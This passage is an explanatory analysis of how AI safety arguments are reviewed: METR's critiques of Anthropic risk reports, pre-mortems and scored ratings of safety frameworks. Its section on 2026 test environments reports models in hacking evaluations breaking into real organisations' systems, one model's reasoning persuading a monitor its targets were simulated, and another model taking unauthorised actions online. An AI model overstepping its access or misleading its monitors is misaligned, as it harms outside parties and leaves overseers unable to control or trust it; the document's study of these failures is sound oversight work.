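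The larger problem is that the lowest option, "below 50%", covers such a wide range. If each of the fifteen respondents had thought the chance was 30%, all of them would have ticked that box, and the result would have looked like unanimous reassurance. A bigger sample would not help, since a thousand people ticking the same box would still show only that each put the chance somewhere between 0% and 50%. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

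METR also criticised how Anthropic ran the survey. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that their answers were a main input to deciding whether the model needed a stricter safety level, and it labelled the table containing the crucial question as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the results towards lower risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

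METR also doubted that employees can judge this well, citing its own trials of how AI affects programmers' work. In its 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they overrated Opus 4.6, and the survey erred on the side of caution. The survey's wording and follow-ups would have pushed answers in the opposite direction. Nobody can tell from the survey which effect was larger, so it is weak evidence either way.

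### Two steps without an argument

A perfect survey would still have left gaps further up. METR graded five claims, shortened here:

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields, with AI research as an early proxy | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
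| The risk of catastrophe through automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident that the model lacks this ability, its reports must cover more | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agrees |

METR was unsure only about the second row, which contains the step from the model's abilities to the risk, and found two things missing there.

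METR asked Anthropic for an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for the others because it understands that field best, but models won't necessarily master that field first. METR thought Anthropic was probably right about the order, and said that it lacked the expertise in biology or cybersecurity to investigate. It suggested that the argument could draw on comparisons between models and human experts in several fields, or on the impressions of scientists who had tried to automate their own work.

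The other gap is between showing that a model cannot fully automate research and showing that it is not dangerous. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not do everything a research team does. METR replied that a model could speed up AI progress enormously without doing everything. It might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. If choosing what to research takes one-tenth of a team's hours and carrying it out takes the rest, such a model would let the same people direct up to ten times as much work, provided they had enough computers to run it.

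Both objections are undercutting defeaters, because Anthropic's premise can be true while the risk is still substantial. The problems with the survey are mostly undermining defeaters. METR offered no rebutting defeater, which would have been evidence that Opus 4.6 could automate research. This is a large part of why METR could still accept the conclusion.

### Accepting a conclusion and rejecting its argument

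METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the model had been on public sale for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also sent METR further information privately, including examples of the model's mistakes.

METR can agree with a claim and still find the argument for it flawed, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The grades in METR's table cover separate questions, and "agrees" means only that METR believes the claim, not that Anthropic showed it to be true.

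If Anthropic used the same kind of survey for a stronger model, METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 would not support the new argument, because METR did not base that agreement on the survey.

A second difficulty is that months of uneventful public use are good evidence about a model but come only after its release. Anthropic could not have used this evidence when deciding whether to release Opus 4.6, and a model that a company uses only internally never builds up this public record. The evidence also depends on somebody noticing and reporting a breakthrough, and a firm that had automated part of its research might prefer to keep quiet.

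The severity scale can also mislead readers. An issue is critical only if it makes METR seriously doubt the key conclusion, and METR's doubts depend on everything it knows, including evidence from outside the argument. An argument could therefore fail completely without receiving a single critical grade. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more, and would have graded some issues critical if Anthropic had provided too little. The issues under "rigour" are a better guide to the quality of a company's argument than the bottom line.

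METR also published two versions of this review. The later one accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, so it omits the miscounted survey answer, which METR graded as a significant issue in the original, and describes the information as "sufficient". METR recommends the original and explains the differences in an appendix, but someone who opened only the later version could miss that Anthropic had described its main evidence inaccurately.

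### The autumn 2026 reviews

In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August report, which has eight numbered claims and depends heavily on Claim 1. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they said the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

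Some of the material Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Claim 5 relies heavily on the monitors, so it is weaker than public readers could tell.

As in 2025, METR accepted the rating mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability is the reason most certain to stop applying, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. METR's agreement in October 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2027.

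In November METR studied automated research again, with far better access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

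The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

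METR's objection from May was significant but did not change the verdict on Opus 4.6. By November it had become the central question about the newer models, because progress had roughly doubled even though AI had not fully automated Anthropic's research, which people still ran.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which applies if the speed-up is observed or expected. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which they call an early warning.

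Anthropic's public wording had given a different impression. In August it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic hedged more in the private text. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. That is below two, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. This seems right, because a reader who takes "not yet" at face value will assume the figure is some way below two.

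Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, concluding from the findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the line. Her comment appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI).

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. So the company accepted that the rule applied without conceding METR's point about the July models. Anthropic's case for low risk can no longer rest on its research being below the threshold and will have to rely more on its safeguards, which METR's October review found to be the weaker part of the argument.

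### What readers can find in the public text

Reviewers without access can still find faults in published risk arguments. In 2025 the website AI Lab Watch argued that companies' reports on dangerous-capability tests mostly don't support the companies' claims. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported that their models often seemed to do well on these tests, yet concluded that the models were not too dangerous, usually without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. METR found the same kind of fault in Anthropic's step from "cannot replace a researcher" to "very low risk".

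Several of METR's objections in May needed no access. Anyone could have noticed that Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as an early proxy, or that a model might speed up research without fully automating it. Anthropic had also reported in its Opus 4.6 system card that five employees first answered differently. METR needed private correspondence to learn the survey's title and framing, what Anthropic said about its follow-ups, and that one answer was missing. In this case, outsiders could find the gaps in the logic themselves, but they needed the company's help to learn that the survey was not the evidence it appeared to be.

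Public readers are also good at comparing documents over time. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) tracked which ratings had changed since February. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the reviewer thought Anthropic wrote with noticeably less conviction, because its best tests no longer separated strong models from weak ones. METR's findings three months later suggest this was a fair reading.

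Careful outsiders came fairly close on the pace of research. METR's estimate did not surprise Mowshowitz, because Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier. He concedes that data on public models alone were compatible with the most plausible alternative, a less alarming explanation in which one model was a big jump and the underlying pace had not changed. Access to scores for unreleased models did not overturn his belief about the pace, but he thinks the scores made that explanation untenable.

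### How independent the reviewers are

METR's reviews carry weight only if METR is free to disagree. Anthropic has had some control over publication throughout, although the terms have changed:

| Review | What Anthropic could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Check the text before publication, on an informal understanding that this was to protect confidential information | Made no changes |
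| May 2026 | Redact, or veto publication | Made no redactions |
| October 2026 | Redact, or veto publication | Made no redactions; METR changed some wording after Anthropic's feedback |
| November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto matters even if nobody uses it, because reviewers may soften a draft to avoid provoking one. It also makes the published reviews a selected group, since the public would never see any that Anthropic had blocked. As a partial remedy, METR was free to say publicly, while working on the May review, that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if none appeared. METR also said it wanted to move to terms under which Anthropic could redact reviews but not block them.

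Anthropic announced terms of that kind on 15 October 2026. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. The review METR published five days later was done under the older terms.

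Better access brought heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This aim is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company whose published case is weaker than its private one. METR could say when a redaction mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

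Before these terms existed, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Part of the evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

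The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. When Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The October terms removed the veto over publication but didn't change METR's status as an invited guest.

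The complaint about closeness is easier to check against evidence, and the evidence is mixed. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in all five reviews, which could mean either that it was too friendly to object or that the models really were low-risk. Its criticisms are more informative, because a captured reviewer would have had little reason to write that the evidence was inadequate, that monitoring was weaker than it looked, or that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold it had told the public it had not reached. METR also took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, though it did accept free use of the models, mostly for analysing data.

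None of this rules out a subtler bias, in which friendly reviewers sincerely criticise the details but give the company the benefit of the doubt on the overall rating. That rating is also where METR relies most on judgement and on evidence that others can't see.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Outsiders would have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they could check its judgement calls. Companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator.

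She thought METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came close enough to this standard that a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The November assessment came six weeks after she wrote and fell well short, because readers could not see most of the evidence that had persuaded METR. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

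## Pre-mortems on safety plans

METR's reviewers worked mainly from claims that Anthropic had already written down. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a plan has failed and try to explain how. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions at work, devised the exercise for project teams.

### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, points out that a medical post-mortem benefits everyone except the patient. He therefore holds his exercise at the start of a project, when the team can still change the plan. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout that the American forecasting agency adapted from an earlier book of his, adds the timings:

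1. Everyone gets to know the plan.
2. The leader announces that it has failed, completely and embarrassingly, but doesn't say why.
3. Each person spends three minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including the ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. People take turns to read out one reason each until the whole list is on a whiteboard. Klein has the project manager go first.
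5. The team deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and arranges another meeting about the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list to see whether any of the problems are emerging.

According to Klein, this helps because people with doubts about a project often keep quiet while their colleagues are planning it. Once the leader tells everyone to assume the project has failed, a doubter can look clever instead of disloyal by giving a good reason for the failure. In one session on software for military planners, a man who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. McDermott (2023), who worked for Klein as a new graduate, remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful and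 says the exercise got everyone talking.

### Where it differs from other methods

| Method | Starting point | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Defeater analysis | The written argument | Why might this claim, or this step, be wrong? |
| Red-teaming | The working system | Can we break it? |
| Hazard analysis | The system's parts | What happens if this part fails? |
| Pre-mortem | An imagined failure of the whole plan | What went wrong? |

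Where people start affects which problems they find. In another of Klein's sessions, an executive attributed the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project to interest fading when the chief executive retired. A red team's attacks wouldn't uncover this problem, and an engineer checking a system part by part would have no reason to list it. A critic looking for defeaters might find it, but only if the company had claimed that its commitment would last, or if the critic noticed that the argument depended on that commitment lasting.

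A pre-mortem is also much less systematic than a hazard analysis. It ends when people run out of ideas, whereas someone doing a hazard analysis can check that they have considered every part. According to the weather service's handout, Klein claims that his method is more effective than red teams, which he considers expensive. That comparison is doubtful for AI, because a red team can discover things about a model that nobody in the pre-mortem knows.

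### More reasons, or better ones?

Klein's 2007 article cites one experiment, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989. In it, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. Someone who would otherwise have listed ten causes might list thirteen, and the extra three could all be far-fetched. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, Klein misreported the result when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

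Several later studies measured confidence instead. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a swine flu lockdown, using one of five methods. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, got a similar result with 53 students and a plan for handling a possible security breach at their university. Confidence fell more among students who imagined that the plan had failed than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those working in groups did not differ significantly from those working alone. That is mildly encouraging for an outsider reading a company's framework alone, although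 the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and neither result shows that they were. Other psychologists have found that people who explain an imagined event tend to think it more likely afterwards. Some of the fall in confidence may therefore come from explaining an imagined failure, even if the plan is good. The recovery in confidence is also a concern, because a company's staff who imagine a disaster, write down fixes and feel reassured may be trusting fixes that nobody has tested.

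The best evidence on quality comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a torpedo with a new fuse, a scenario based on a real project. Expert judges scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at finding risks that the people on the real project had missed.

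This is the only one of these experiments in which researchers compared the imagined causes with a real failure. But 101 people make at most 25 teams of that size, or about a dozen for each method, and brainstorming is a fairly weak method to compare against. The researchers didn't test defeater analysis or red teaming.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a pre-mortem became less overconfident, but they were more inclined to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were also no more likely than others to do anything to improve their results.

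The effect was found in people planning their own week, so it may be weaker in a company's safety team. If it carries over, participants in AI developers' pre-mortems would often name reckless rivals and slow governments as causes of failure. Those dangers are real, but they are the ones a developer can do least about. The person running the session could ask everyone for at least one cause that the company controls.

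### A worked pre-mortem

Some published documents come close to a pre-mortem on an AI developer's plan, such as the list of eight pathways in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. But that list covers only what a model might do. A pre-mortem on the company's whole policy would also cover what staff, partners and executives might do. Companies may well hold such pre-mortems in private.

The following example is about an imaginary company that tests every new model in four fields before release. If a model reaches a threshold in any field, the company must add safeguards that its leadership judges adequate before releasing it. In the scenario, it is December 2028, a disaster involving an advanced AI model has happened, and the company's staff followed the policy throughout. The last condition is there to stop everyone from writing "somebody broke the rules". The right-hand column uses the six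 premises behind Google's rule, plus the premise that models do no great damage before release.

| Imagined cause | Premise it breaks |
|---|---|
| Criminals used the model to start a run on several banks, and nobody had tested for financial harm | The tracked domains cover the dangers |
| Testers let the model work for a day at a time, but its users let it work for a month | The tests detect the ability in time |
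| Better tools appeared after release and made an old model dangerous | The tests detect the ability in time |
| Users split a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts | The safeguards suffice |
| Thieves got into an outside tester's account and used a version without safeguards | The safeguards suffice |
| The model reached the threshold a year early, when staff were already using it inside the company | The safeguards are ready when needed |
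| A rival launched first, and leadership judged half-finished safeguards adequate | The company acts when acting is costly |
| Another developer released an equally capable model with no safeguards | Other developers do not undo the result |
| The model got out of a test and damaged a hospital's records | Models do no great damage before release |
| The testers sent their warning to a manager who had left | None of the seven |

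The cause in the last row breaks none of the listed premises, and any such cause shows that the list is incomplete. The tests did detect the ability, and the leadership would have acted if it had known. But the policy also depends on test results reaching the people who make the decision, which is easy to overlook when reading a framework and easy to fix.

Sorting the causes by premise also shows which premises have none. Such a premise may be sturdy, or the group may lack anyone who knows that part of the company. The second explanation is more likely when outsiders do the exercise. Klein's story about the laptops depended on a man who knew which computers people used in the field, and on developers who had the answer ready. Outsiders can still turn each row into a question for the company. For the test that got out, they could ask who checks that a test computer has no route to the internet,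 and how often. A company could answer that without revealing secrets.

### The test environments of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. (Mowshowitz's figure for runs with open access is this same number, so his wording goes further than Anthropic's.)

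In six of the runs, models in hacking exercises against fictional targets got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment with Anthropic. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

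Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

These incidents contradicted the premise that models do no great damage before release. Google's and OpenAI's frameworks partly addressed the risk of such damage, but both require most of their safeguards against misuse only for release.

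Any rule that triggers safeguards when a model crosses a threshold has another problem. The company learns that a model is dangerous by testing it, so safeguards that depend on the result can't protect anyone during that first test. Testers also often switch off protections to find out the most a model can do. In these runs, Anthropic left out the monitoring and filters it uses for released models. After the incidents, it wrote that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", a premise that every safety conclusion based on such tests had already depended on.

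From early April, Anthropic ran a company-wide security drive to find weaknesses, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company wrote, "What this work missed was evaluations." For those, it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment. It now asks outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor each run in real time.

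A team would make changes like these in Klein's fifth step, and a second pre-mortem could start from them. One imagined cause might be that a model persuades its monitor that its actions are harmless. Anthropic tested this on the incident records and found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the most worrying case because the reasoning persuaded it that the targets were simulated and the model was doing no real harm.

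A milder version of the table's stolen tester account has happened. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in March, and that others probed its systems in May. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. It also reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of AI agents hacking outsiders.

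### Guarding against hindsight

The row about a test that got out is not evidence that a short pre-mortem would have prevented the incidents, because anyone writing that row now already knows about them.

Knowing the outcome strongly affects such judgements. The online essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people decided whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Of those who saw only the information available beforehand, 76% thought a flood so unlikely that no precautions were needed. Of those who were also told that a flood had happened, 57% thought it had been so likely that the city was legally negligent. A third group was also told about the flood and explicitly instructed to avoid hindsight bias, but 56% still found the city negligent.

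Since a warning doesn't help, it is better to ask how much detail someone would have needed to foresee. A test computer having internet access by mistake is an ordinary fault, and checking for it is ordinary security work. It seems plausible that somebody would have written it down in 2025, but alongside dozens of other plausible faults, most of which never happened.

Few people would have foreseen how the models behaved once they were online, and even Anthropic at first misjudged why they behaved that way. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning suggested that they took the real systems for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. It concluded that the models had been biased towards believing they were in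 a simulation, and reckless about the harm if they were wrong. Anthropic had complete records of a real failure and still needed about six weeks to correct its account of the cause, so the causes people list in three minutes for a failure that hasn't happened deserve much less trust.

Pre-mortems can be useful even without a theory of why a model would keep going. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as it intended, so a team that had written only "the test computer was online" could have prevented them.

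The same fix would not have prevented every incident that summer. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. In another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions they had not authorised. A pre-mortem team would have needed a separate row for each incident, or one broader row about running a capable model without its usual protections.

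Researchers could test pre-mortems fairly by checking their predictions against later events. Several teams could each spend an hour on a pre-mortem of a current framework, while other teams spent an hour criticising it in the ordinary way. Each team would deposit a dated list of the problems it predicted. Two years later, judges who did not know which method had produced each list could compare the lists with what had gone wrong, counting false alarms as well as correct predictions.

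## Scored ratings of safety frameworks

Raters ask the same questions about every company's documents and turn the answers into scores, so readers can compare companies and check whether a document has improved. The most detailed ratings of safety frameworks come from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they published their reasoning, the passages they relied on and suggestions for improvement.

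### From a document to a percentage

The criteria adapt risk-management practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They fall into four groups, which the team calls dimensions, and each counts for a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds the dangers it should worry about.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would warn it that it was near the limit.
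- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards and the checks that they still work.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

The raters gave each framework one of seven scores on each criterion: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention the criterion, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. The steps are smaller at the ends because the team wanted to distinguish companies that say nothing from those that say very little.

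Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). On some criteria, a company can also gain marks by letting outsiders check its work.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all the scores, checking the reasoning and whether the team had scored companies consistently. Stelling and colleagues describe their deliberately demanding criteria as aspirational and say that low scores are natural in a field so much younger than aviation.

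SaferAI's first edition, in October 2024, considered everything a company published, including research papers and the model cards released with new models. From the July 2025 edition onwards, SaferAI scored only frameworks, because a framework is a continuing commitment, while a paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown harms in a 2022 paper, but the raters could not tell whether it still did this in 2025. The narrower scope also stops large companies from scoring higher just by publishing more.

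The third version of the study mentions events of early 2026 but scores frameworks from 2025, so its Anthropic score is for the policy of May 2025, not the February 2026 rewrite.

### One criterion, from text to score

A risk tolerance is the most risk that a company is willing to accept. An example in the study's glossary is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Five of the 65 criteria concern risk tolerance. Three cover how the company states it (in words, with probabilities attached, or fully in numbers), and together they make up 80% of the risk-tolerance score. The other two cover whether the company consulted the public or regulators and whether it justified any departure from the norms of other industries.

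The scores for stating a tolerance in words show how the raters read a text:

| Company | What the raters found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Thresholds that mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", without a definition of either term | 10% |
| Anthropic | A promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels", without saying what those are | 25% |
| OpenAI | A definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars), not clearly tied to its thresholds | 50% |
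| xAI | A limit for misuse of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control over AI | 50% |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each area of risk | 75% |

On the criterion about probabilities, Meta got 10% because it hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on measuring risks. Every company scored 0% on the criterion for a fully numerical risk tolerance. Meta's three scores of 75%, 10% and 0% average 28%. That average counts for 80% of the risk tolerance score, and Meta scored 0% on the two process criteria that make up the rest, so its total was 22%, the highest of any company.

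Meta's 75% is hard to defend. The criterion is whether the company "clearly and explicitly" sets out the risk it will accept. Yet the raters write that Meta's list of outcomes is "implicitly" a tolerance. One of those outcomes is widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud, but naming an outcome to prevent does not specify how much risk of it is acceptable. xAI scored lower even though it was more precise about severity, apparently because it tracks loss of control without setting a limit for it. Meta's framework did not cover loss of control, so the raters could not mark it down for a missing limit and instead penalised the omission under risk identification.

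### The results

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
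| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best on every criterion | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The last row is for an imaginary company that copied the best-scoring passage on every criterion. It would score 51%, almost three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by borrowing from one another. They have most to gain in governance, where practices such as risk committees and internal audit have a long history in banking and aviation. In risk analysis, even this imaginary company would score only 28%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet. That fits the difficulty Barrett's team had in justifying numbers for a cyber safety case.

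The 51% is probably somewhat too high. It combines the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, so if the raters were a little too generous to one company, that error can raise the composite. A practice that works at Amazon also may not work at Magic, a much smaller company. In addition, 24 of the 65 top scores come from companies outside the five that the study treats as leading in model ability. Those companies may find it easier to promise a lot because their models are less likely to require them to keep those promises.

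No company scored above 10% for committing to look, before release, for dangers it hasn't already listed. These low scores matter for the premise that the domains a company tracks cover the dangers. Methods for finding unlisted dangers exist, such as letting testers explore a model without a fixed list of harms. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated workstream for new categories of risk, but OpenAI later removed it. Meta scored highest for looking for new dangers after release, because it plans workshops with experts and says it may add new areas of risk.

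Companies also scored badly on measures against loss of control, where the median was 6%. They mostly described research they hoped to do.

### Commitments that got weaker

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while the team was scoring, and both weakened some commitments. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the final version, in August, it dropped the testing commitment and wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI's Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final version left them out.

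Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the 2x example and changed the baseline to "historical rates". Without a number, the threshold is harder to check. METR could challenge Anthropic's statement that its research had not sped up "by a factor of 2" because there was a figure to compare with the evidence. The new version of Google DeepMind's framework also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

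Stelling and colleagues point out that such changes can have innocent explanations. A company may have learned that an old commitment was badly designed, or may have simplified the public text while tightening its private rules. But neither company explained its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether this is what happened. In 2026, after the scoring period had closed, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally and published its reasons at length, so critics could dispute them.

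The team also records that Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security had to withstand, and did so one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which needed that level of security. The timing is the main reason for suspicion, because a company is under the most pressure to relax its standard when it is preparing a release. But that is also when it is likely to find the standard's faults.

### Other raters ask different questions

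*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a much shorter scheme when only four companies had published frameworks. The three worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. Their rubric has seven criteria, broken down into 21 indicators, and a grader gives each criterion a letter from A to F.

| Category | Criteria |
|---|---|
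| Effectiveness: would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Adherence: will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff who carry it out |
| Assurance: can outsiders confirm both? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

The credibility criterion covers how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable, and whether there is a logical path from thresholds, tests and safeguards to that result. A company could adopt every recommended practice and still get a poor grade. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might forbid training the most advanced models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. SaferAI's raters, by contrast, check whether the company has written down each of 65 items.

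Broad questions are closer to what matters than narrow ones, but they are harder to check, and two graders may answer them very differently. A company can do well on every narrow question and still have a plan that doesn't work. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell six levels apart. They also leave the seven criteria unweighted, although these are unlikely to be equally important. SaferAI's team expects frameworks that do well on its 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too. This is plausible, but the sample grades in the GovAI paper can't be used to test it because they are only illustrations.

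The rubric also has a feasibility criterion, which measures how difficult the commitments are to meet. SaferAI's ratings have no clear counterpart, so a company that promises more than it can deliver may score well with SaferAI and badly on feasibility.

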